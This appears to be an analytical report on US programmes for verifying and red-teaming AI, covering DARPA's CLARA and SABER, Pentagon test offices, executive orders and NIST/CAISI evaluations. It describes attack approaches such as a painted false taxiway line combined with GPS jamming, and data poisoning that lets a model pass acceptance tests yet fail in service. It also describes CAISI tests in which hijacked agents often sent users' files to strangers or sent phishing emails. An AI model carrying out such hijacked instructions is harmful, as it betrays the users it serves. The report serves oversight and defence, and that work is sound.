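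Grosof gives the example of DeepProbLog, software that trains a neural network and a set of rules together. In a standard exercise, the software receives pictures of two handwritten digits and their sum, but not the value of each digit. The rules define addition. If the network classifies a 5 as a 6, the sum comes out wrong, and the error passes back through the rules to correct the network.

Grosof also cites a 2015 pilot that used rules to check compliance with a US banking regulation. It was about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual process used for comparison and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. These are rough figures from the pilot's own developers. The task was to apply written rules, which suits logic far better than a perception task such as finding a lorry in fog.

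DARPA set these targets:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Full verifiability, with no more errors than the best existing system | The same |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least one learning and one reasoning | At least two learning and one reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when producing answers | Polynomial in training too |
| Reliability on the whole task | Better than the best existing system | The same |
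| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the best existing system |

"Polynomial" means that computing time grows as a fixed power of the amount of knowledge in the system, rather than doubling with each new item. Teams propose their own tasks and the existing systems to beat, which gives them some incentive to choose weak systems, although they also have to solve shared problems at two hackathons. A separate team validates the results.

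CLARA lasts 24 months, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that some teams will develop methods while others build a software library to connect them. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) limits each award to $2 million, which has to cover computing costs and any hackathon winnings. Software and algorithms should be open source, and DARPA strongly prefers open data so that teams can use each other's work. DARPA (2026) amended the call for proposals to move the expected start to 22 June 2026, so the first phase would end in September 2027.

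### Where the guarantees stop

The toy network had two inputs, whereas TaxiNet takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and passes them through 24 layers. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that proofs about a complete vehicle become intractable when its sensors produce images. Yel, Carpenter and colleagues similarly write in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning* that reachability analysis, which calculates the states a vehicle could get into, can provide safety guarantees but takes a lot of computation.

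Assured Autonomy teams responded by proving properties of something smaller than the network, such as a table of its errors or the program that chooses between monitors. CLARA relies on simplifying the reasoning. In one of Grosof's examples, a full table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, they need only 60 tables of 2¹⁰ entries each, a total of 61,440.

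The saving depends on the groups being independent, which they may not be. Fog, for example, can cause errors in several sensors at once. A prospective bidder objected that in practice the structure is often unknown or changes with the data. DARPA replied that learning the structure is one of the programme's challenges, and that doing so would not necessarily make the problem intractable again.

A correct proof may still concern the wrong property. TaxiNet's designers scaled its output so that its estimates always fall within the safe range. This makes it easy to prove that the network will never report an aircraft off the taxiway, but *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the system can still reach an unsafe state. Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed this by analysing the network, controller and aircraft together, but the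 result still depends on the safety requirement chosen. Theirs allowed the aircraft to stray 8 metres from the taxiway centreline, while Fremont and colleagues used Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres, so an aircraft could meet the first limit and fail the second.

CLARA faces the same difficulty more severely. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Software can prove that a plan obeys the rule, but a network has to recognise the bus, and its outputs are probabilities. DARPA wants systems to report how uncertain those probabilities are, for instance by telling an officer that the chance of a bus near the target is between 2% and 10%. The range shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but the officer still has to decide what risk is acceptable, and the range may be wrong if the network has never encountered a bus like this one.

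Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for every method here. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume no distribution shift, meaning that pictures in service will come from the same distribution as the ones they measured. To address this problem, Assured Autonomy added monitors that recognise unfamiliar conditions and switch to something safer. An aircraft can stop on a taxiway, but not while avoiding a collision in the air or deciding whether to abandon a landing, which are among the second-phase problems that Cofer lists.

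Deliberate attacks are even harder to account for. A false centre line painted on the taxiway could fool both TaxiNet and the Collins vision monitor. The GPS monitor is less vulnerable, although the Collins design uses the vision estimate to correct it. If an attacker also jammed GPS, the vision monitor would take over, and the aircraft could follow the false line without triggering the safety system.

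## Attacking military AI in field tests: SABER and the Pentagon's test offices

In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for SABER, a programme in which a red team attacks self-driving military vehicles and drones outdoors. An attack that combines a false line on the ground with GPS jamming is hard to assess without a field test, because its success depends on the light, the terrain and what the attackers learn beforehand.

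### Why laboratory results can mislead

In most published experiments on attacks on AI, the researchers have a copy of the model and can edit its inputs directly. An enemy would have to obtain the model, or attack without a copy, and get the attack in front of a moving sensor. The programme's broad agency announcement, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), therefore treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound on success in the field, and leaves open whether attacks come close to it in practice.

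Laboratory work can also understate the danger because researchers usually attack only the model. An opponent could interfere with the sensors, the stored training data or the links between components as well, and use one kind of attack to help another. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, marks eight points at which someone could interfere with the development or use of a single drone in his slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). He said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that "what we haven't fully explored is how an adversary can combine these things".

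The risk in the field may therefore be smaller or larger than the experiments suggest. DARPA calls the risk "largely unknown" on the programme's web page, *SABER*. An army that overestimates it may turn down a vehicle that would have saved its drivers' lives. If the army underestimates the risk, it may not discover the mistake until combat.

The Pentagon's established procedures for testing cybersecurity end with a mock attack on the system in realistic conditions. Bastian found no equivalent for AI and listed what was missing: suitable tools, tested attack procedures, a testing ground, and guidelines for certifying a red team. Companies use red teams on their own AI, but SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports Bastian's view that they concentrate on large language models and neglect the older kinds of machine learning that military vehicles use.

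### One exercise on the ground and one in the air

SABER consists of two exercises, each lasting nine months:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Its task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Outcome measured | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Cameras and perhaps thermal imaging |
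| Planned travel | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three it adds tools that DARPA's contractors have developed or adapted for the programme.

DARPA chose systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, but has not publicly identified the models. In a question to DARPA, one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme on fast off-road driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. DARPA has since held RACER's eighth and final experiment at an army training centre in California.

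Average speed is a sensible outcome to measure, because a vehicle that misperceives its surroundings will often slow down or stop rather than crash, and a late delivery of ammunition can be useless. But it is a coarse measure, because it hardly changes if a vehicle drives normally nine times and runs into a group of soldiers on the tenth.

Several contractors develop ways of attacking the AI, and another combines their work into a single toolkit. The developers of the vehicles and drones, known as the blue teams, supply the systems. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks alongside the contractors and measures the results. In GARD, DARPA separated the people who built defences from the people who scored them, whereas SABER's government team scores attacks it helps carry out. However, the team isn't competing against other bidders, so it has less reason to exaggerate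 its results.

### What the attackers know and what counts as an attack

In its announcement, DARPA does not offer the red team passwords, ready-made backdoors or a copy of the model, so the team has to gain access itself as well as mount the attack.

DARPA softened this rule slightly in its answers to bidders' questions, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It promised the red team general information about each system and said that it would try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attackers cannot even query the system. This variation is useful because it can show how much protection secrecy gives a model. If attacks work almost as well without a copy of the model, the money spent on keeping it secret might be better spent on improving it.

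In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. The red team is allowed to break into a computer to alter the model or its sensor data so that the model steers the vehicle the wrong way, but not to take over the steering directly, because ordinary cybersecurity tests already cover that. This rule makes sense for a research programme, but an enemy would use whichever method was easier, so a buyer would need the results of both kinds of test to know how vulnerable a vehicle is.

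The systems also come with working equipment for retraining their models, so the red team can try poisoning. DARPA gives the example of tampered data that makes a model perform worse in one environment but still perform well on test ranges. A vehicle with that fault could pass every acceptance test and then fail where the army sends it. DARPA said it would test poisoned data, but would not guarantee that the blue team would train on whatever the red team planted.

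Bidders also asked whether they could help the blue teams make their systems more robust, and DARPA replied that defence was out of scope, though the blue teams would get feedback. The red team will experiment with how well it can hide its attacks, and learn from each experiment, but it will not face defenders who keep changing their system in response. The results will therefore describe systems roughly as their developers delivered them. A fielded system might do better if its operators notice an attack and adapt, or worse if they have fallen behind on updates.

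SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data (as object detectors do) rather than generate text or images. DARPA expects these models to be the first in wide military use. SABER therefore excludes the agents that the armed forces are now adopting. The US Army's Project Griffin, for example, is meant to use agents that read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an army official asking for help to ensure that the agents do not "inadvertently increase our attack surface", meaning the number of places where an enemy can get in.

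### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures success with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so 1 means the attack had no effect and 0 means the system stopped working. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *θ* add up to 1 and reflect how much *P*, *T* and *C* each matter in the setting. A higher score means a more effective red team.

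Including time and cost is reasonable, because an attack that takes a month to prepare and needs rare equipment is less of a threat than one a soldier can set up in an hour. DARPA wants the score to exceed the first experiment's baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so *P* is 0.5. The attack has a scaled time of 0.6 and a scaled cost of 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The sum in the formula is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50, which gives a score of 2. The month-nine target is then 2.8. If time and cost stay the same, the red team has to slow the vehicle to about 4 km/h to reach that target. It could also reach it by leaving the vehicle at 10 km/h and cutting the time and cost of the attack by 57%. Both changes raise the score equally, but the difference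 between them would matter a great deal to a soldier waiting for supplies.

With these weights, a red team that does nothing also scores 2. It leaves *P* at 1 but spends no time or money, so the sum is again 0.50. Giving performance a weight of 0.8, and time and cost 0.1 each, largely solves the problem. The attack above still scores 2, but doing nothing scores only 1.25. DARPA has not published its weights, and they may differ between the two exercises. DARPA also planned to set the scales for time and cost only after each baseline experiment. A score for drones will therefore not be comparable with a score for ground vehicles, and neither will mean much without *P*.

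The slides and the announcement also define *P* differently for drones. Bastian's slides divide the rate of failed missions under attack by the rate of successful missions without an attack. Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved. The announcement compares performance under attack with performance without one, which for drones would mean comparing success rates. DARPA almost certainly intends the announcement's definition.

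A larger difficulty is working out what caused any improvement. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the new tools can assess a system more effectively than one without them. But the same people will attack the same kind of vehicle four times in nine months, and would probably improve even with their old tools. The published design has no comparison team that practises for as long without the new tools, so a 40% rise would show that the red team had improved but not how much the tools had helped.

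### The contracts and the schedule

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts began on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a government contracts database entry, and BAE Systems' up to $3.9 million (HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*). Both end on 31 January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids. It is paying BAE's costs plus a fee because the research is too uncertain for a fixed price, according to the official award notice republished in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).

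In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a third contract, worth $4 million over two years. Kitware is developing attacks that work in the physical world and will take part in the field tests with its partner, Scientific Systems Company. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, which has to pay for eight experiments, each a week long, and the research between them. DARPA warned bidders to expect a "limited budget".

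Counting from February 2026, DARPA's schedule would put the four experiments of the ground-vehicle exercise in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise would fall between March and November 2027. DARPA has not announced any results.

SABER may never publish much, because it is a Secret programme. Everyone at its field experiments needs a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. GARD released public tools and papers, but it used no military systems. SABER is more realistic but less open, so outside researchers will probably have no way to check whether its attacks were strong or its scores fair.

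### Software for routine tests

The Pentagon cannot send a specialist red team into the field for every new version of every model, so most testing has to be cheaper. Within SABER, DARPA aims to automate part of the work. Bastian's slides describe a future AI agent that would take a description of a system and recommend attacks to try on it.

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, took over some of GARD's tools. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme supplies software for testing models before anyone installs them in a vehicle. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the programme as a response to military programmes each building their own test tools, with little assurance that these were mature or would work together. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) set the goal of a compatible set of tools that testers could use on many kinds of model.

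HEART, the part of JATIC that deals with deliberate attacks, is a selection from GARD's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to its documentation, HEART adds guides, examples and a graphical interface for people who write little code. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists a toolkit from Kitware that alters images in the way a real sensor might, to test robustness without an attacker. A team testing the drone that misses lorries could use HEART to calculate a patch and Kitware's toolkit to degrade the images.

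These tests are quick and repeatable, but they have the weakness that led DARPA to start SABER. The tester has the model, controls its inputs and leaves out the rest of the vehicle. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. JATIC scores can be used to identify models that need closer examination, but a good score rules out only the attacks that the tester tried.

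In its 2022 presentation, CDAO also raised the question of how to monitor systems after they enter service. It expected that performance would decline as conditions drifted away from the training data and that opponents would adapt to each system's weaknesses, two problems that testing before delivery cannot settle.

### The test director's manual

Operational testing, carried out in conditions close to combat, is the last independent check on a major weapon before the armed forces rely on it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees it and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures that included rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests. DARPA lists DOT&E first among the organisations it hopes will use SABER's results, ahead of US Cyber Command and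 an army office that simulates threats.

The office's rules for AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Developers may use one set of data to train a model, another to adjust it and a third to test it, which they share with the testers. The testers must also have an independent set that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data, to show whether the model is robust to changing conditions. Like NIST's hidden models in TrojAI, this set protects against developers tuning a model to its test. The manual also requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after the model enters service.

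The manual is less firm about deliberate attacks. It gives "robustness against adversarial inputs" as an example of something to measure, but lists performance under attack only among the things that tests of the model "may include". Tests of the complete system must evaluate the consequences of its vulnerabilities, but the manual doesn't explicitly require testers to find them by attacking the AI. A programme manager short of time could argue that a paper analysis was enough. The omission is understandable because, according to DARPA, nobody in the department had the tools or trained people for a realistic attack when the manual was issued in December 2024. If SABER succeeds, a lack of tools and trained people will no longer justify it.

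Until test methods are more mature, the manual excludes generative AI, as SABER does, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests, done while a system is still in development.

### A smaller test office

Less than six months after the manual took effect, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

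The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted the office's civilian positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The last row adds up its figures for all units:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |

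By January 2026 the office had recovered half of its original civilian positions. The cyber assessment programme was almost back to its former size, but the land unit, which would presumably deal with self-driving ground vehicles, had barely grown.

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the fall, not only the staff cuts. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two congressional armed services committees quote GAO's conclusion that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, some in fields they did not know. They had also lost access to the contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

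The letter's signatories want the cuts reversed and do not present Hegseth's side at length. Still, the findings they quote come from GAO auditors, and by May 2026 the department had not given Congress an analysis supporting the cuts. Hegseth's argument would be stronger if someone had shown which of the lost work was redundant.

None of GAO's findings is specific to AI, but several matter more for AI than for other equipment. Developers can retrain a model every few weeks, so a test soon goes out of date, and under the manual, testers are expected to keep up. Analysing an attack on a model also takes specialist knowledge. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E called on the department to recruit, train and retain people with AI skills.

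Faster purchasing creates another gap in oversight. The Pentagon can buy equipment through the middle tier of acquisition, a route meant to deliver it within a few years. According to GAO's letter, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026. GAO also reported concerns that the armed forces were using this and other fast routes to avoid operational tests. It suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these projects and of classified ones. It also raised DOT&E's need for more secure workspace, which the office will need to use the results of a Secret programme such as SABER.

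Congress has already tried to protect the office's funding. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of the budget request published that April, lists $112 million for operational testing in fiscal 2027, down from $336 million the year before. Section 904 gives little protection if the department can decide that a third of the money is enough. The next authorisation act could set a firmer rule, but Congress had not passed one when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 request.

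In December 2025 GAO also made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's wider testing policies, after finding that the rules for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. Early involvement is especially useful for a learned model, because a tester who discovers at the end that the training data left out fog cannot easily get it added. According to the letter, the department and the armed forces had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations by August 2026.

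### What the public can find out

The public can read the Pentagon's test manual, download much of its test software and see what DARPA is paying for SABER, but it cannot see how any named military system performed when a red team attacked its AI.

Some of this secrecy is justified. If a report showed that a certain pattern stops a certain vehicle, an enemy could use it until engineers fixed the fault, which may take months because the model has to be retrained and retested. But secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the lack of published results for systems already in service. Bastian said in 2025 that the Pentagon had no well-developed way to assess these systems for such weaknesses, so for many of them there may be no results to withhold.

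DOT&E's annual reports used to give the public an unclassified summary of how major weapons had performed in tests. According to the letter, the office had removed all of them from its website by 31 July 2026. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever a report is classified or restricted. The signatories asked the department to restore the old reports and continue publishing new ones.

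DOT&E could publish how many of the AI systems it oversees have undergone red-team testing, how many failed, and how many of those passed a second test after repairs. These figures would not reveal how to attack the systems, and they would show whether SABER's methods had become part of routine testing.

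## US executive orders on trustworthy AI and what agencies produced

Outside the Pentagon, much of the US government's work on testing AI has followed presidential orders. Trump and Biden signed three between 2019 and 2023, and NIST and other agencies responded with plans, guidance, test software and eventually a centre that tests commercial models. Trump revoked the most demanding of the three, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, but most of the technical work continued.

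### A standards plan, a list of uses and a risk framework

In Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump asked NIST for a plan on AI standards. The plan had to cover which standards the government needed most, which standards bodies agencies should join, and what might help or hinder American leadership. NIST published it on time, in August 2019. The plan named nine areas that needed standards, including performance testing, risk management and trustworthiness, but contained no standards itself. It also recommended research on how to write trustworthiness into a standard.

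Executive Order 13960 followed in December 2020. It set principles for using AI and required civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and to fix or retire any that conflicted with those principles. Congress wrote a similar requirement into law in 2022, so a president can no longer end the lists by revoking the order. The lists show where agencies use AI, but agencies don't have to include how well a system performed in unfamiliar conditions or under attack.

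Congress, rather than either executive order, directed NIST to write its best-known product, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The requirement was in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework has four functions: deciding who in an organisation is responsible for risk ("govern"), describing the system's purpose and setting ("map"), testing the system ("measure") and deciding what to do about the results ("manage").

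Most of the framework's advice on robustness comes under "measure". An organisation should show that its system is valid and reliable, record how far those results hold outside the conditions under which it was developed, and evaluate its security and resilience. For example, an agency that used a drone to count vehicles near a wildfire might record that nobody had tested the detector in smoke. The framework is voluntary, so the agency could still fly the drone.

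### What Biden ordered in 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These are the instructions that bear most closely on robustness:

| Instruction | Deadline | What agencies produced | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a companion to NIST's framework for generative AI | 270 days | NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | NIST kept it as voluntary guidance |
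| Write guidelines for red-team tests | 270 days | NIST drafts on preventing misuse, July 2024 and January 2025 | The order to write them lapsed |
| Help to make testbeds available | 270 days | NIST's Dioptra software, July 2024 | The code stayed public |
| Make developers of the largest models report to the government | 90 days | Reports to the Commerce Department, then a proposed rule in September 2024 | Commerce never made the rule final |
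| Add NIST's framework to safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then take steps to make them compulsory | 180 days, then 240 more | Homeland Security guidelines, April 2024 | The guidelines stayed voluntary |

Biden's executive order defined red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws, which could include discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and openings for misuse. These flaws are a much broader category than the attacks GARD studied. But the red-team guidelines excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, so they would not have covered a military drone.

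The reporting duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, until Commerce chose a better threshold. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, training a model at the threshold would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, but real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. An image network such as TaxiNet takes a tiny fraction of that computing to train, so the duty did not cover the small models that researchers had used for most of their work on robustness.

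Developers had to give the government the results of their models' red-team tests and explain how they protected the models' parameters from theft and the training process from sophisticated threats. The requirement on the training process came closest to addressing poisoning. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies were to report their own tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Those tests measure the harm a model could do, not whether it keeps working when someone attacks it.

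### The dispute over burden and legal authority

In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it described as an obstacle to innovation. Trump later called it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order directed mainly at state AI laws.

There is little evidence that Biden's order paralysed American AI companies. They released a series of stronger models while it was in force, and none of them needed permission to train or sell one. The reporting duty applied to a handful of companies that could afford enormous training runs. Critics had better reason to worry about where the order might lead. The Commerce Department could change the reporting thresholds, so smaller companies could not be sure of staying below them, and the order directed officials to work towards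 making voluntary guidance compulsory for critical infrastructure.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain defence supplies. Critics objected that Congress had not meant the Act to support continuing oversight of commercial software. But the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. A model that can find ways into military networks plausibly matters to defence, although a permanent duty to report safety tests looks more like regulation than a survey does. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

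Defenders of the order cared most about having companies use the same tests. If each company picks its own tests, a buyer cannot compare the results, and a company can leave out an attack that its model fails to resist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by testers they select. This omits the tests that the American and British governments run, though they usually need a company's cooperation to test a model before release.

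Some of Trump's allies want common standards as well. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, recommends security standards for companies that build frontier models and for institutions that use agents in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether the government should compel companies to report test results than about whether to test AI.

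### What outlived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 through Order 14148, which listed 78 of Biden's actions to cancel (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, note). Three days later he signed Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order so they could drop or change whatever conflicted with the new policy of keeping American AI dominant (Federal Register, 2025). The order also called for an action plan, which the administration published in July 2025.

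Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions, but documents that agencies have already published stay published unless someone withdraws them. One example is NIST's generative AI profile, which lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. Most of its material on robustness comes under information security, which covers prompt injection and data poisoning. Companies were never required to follow the profile, so revoking the order did not change their obligations under it.

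NIST had also built an earlier version of Dioptra, the test software, before Biden's order asked for testbeds. A user picks a model, a dataset and an attack, and Dioptra measures how much the model's performance falls. It records the settings so that others can repeat the experiment. Its published examples use attacks from ART, the toolbox that GARD improved. As with Armory, how demanding the tests are depends on the attacks that users supply.

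NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, began as a 2019 draft. The latest edition appeared in March 2025, two months after the revocation, with contributors from the American and British AI institutes. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also covers generative AI in much more detail than earlier editions, including attacks on agents. A company describing an attack to a customer needs the same vocabulary whichever party holds the presidency.

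Commerce could not keep requiring companies to report without the president's backing, and the companies had no reason to want it to. NIST's framework is much more secure because it rests on a statute, though the administration could still rewrite it. The action plan called for updates to the framework (*White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*).

In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's guidance to civilian agencies but still required them to test "high-impact" AI before use and to monitor it for changes in the system, its setting or its data. This requirement is the closest of these policies to a binding rule about distribution shift. It applies only to the government's own uses of AI and excludes national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive it in writing.

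### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out much of the work that Biden had given NIST. Revoking Biden's executive order did not close the institute, because the order had not created it.

The institute published its agent-hijacking tests on 17 January 2025, three days before the revocation. Its staff and colleagues at AISI in Britain wrote the new attacks, which worked far more often than the old ones. They designed the attacks for a simulated office, but CAISI reports that these also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and chat workspace. An attacker may therefore need to know little about how a victim has set up an agent.

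The testers also added three kinds of malicious task missing from the public test suite. They tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted web address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied, but success rates varied widely between malicious tasks. This variation matters because an average counts a harmless email to a stranger the same as a program that could take over the user's computer.

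The average success rate after 25 tries reached only 80%. If attempts were independent, an attack that worked one time in ten would succeed at least once in 25 tries about 93% of the time. Some of the attacks must therefore have hardly ever worked, however often the testers repeated them. The model did resist those attacks, though a better attack might have succeeded.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the centre still has voluntary agreements to test companies' models before release, through a process that began under Biden. The tests focus on whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

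### Tests of Chinese models

The centre also began to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST announced the first large one in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

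Gaps this large are unlikely to be accidents of the test. Because DeepSeek's rate cannot exceed 100%, the factor of 12 means that the American models followed the malicious instructions at most about 8% of the time. But the January hijacking tests had shown that such a figure can be a poor guide to how a model handles attacks tailored to it. The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easier to attack, but much weaker evidence that the American ones were safe.

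The centre was also testing foreign rivals of American companies for an administration that wants American AI to dominate, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the tests. They can repeat some of them because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters.

Open publication also limits what the jailbreaking results can show. NIST found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be more robust to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who run their own copy can still get round its safeguards. This matters more for jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker, than for hijacking, where the user is the victim and has good reason to leave the safeguards on.

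Other evaluations have focused more on capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and NIST estimated that the leading Chinese models were roughly eight months behind the leading American ones.

To combine many benchmarks into one score, the centre treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score *a* and each task a difficulty score *d*. On the centre's scale, 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which gives:

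$$P(\text{solves the task})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(a-d)/400}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model 400 points better has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The method can compare models that were given different tests, but it needs many tasks. For Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, NIST had to estimate skill at cyberattacks from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, chance alone could move its result by about 15 percentage points either way.

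A high score here does not mean that a model is robust. If anything, it makes robustness more urgent, because a hijacked agent can do more damage if it is good at writing exploits.

### Agents and a new kind of order in 2026

In January 2026 CAISI asked companies how they measure and improve the security of agents. According to MeriTalk, it wanted the answers for future guidelines and test methods, and named hijacking and backdoors among the dangers. CAISI is also to receive data from the large public red-teaming contest it took part in, including the contestants' attack strategies. Some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models, so a new test based on them would be harder than one based on the attacks in an old public suite.

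In July 2026, NIST launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, it will grade models on data that only NIST can provide. This should make it harder for developers to train on the test data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. The platform grades performance, so a high grade in genomics would not show whether a poisoned dataset could mislead the model.

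Trump returned to pre-release testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit.

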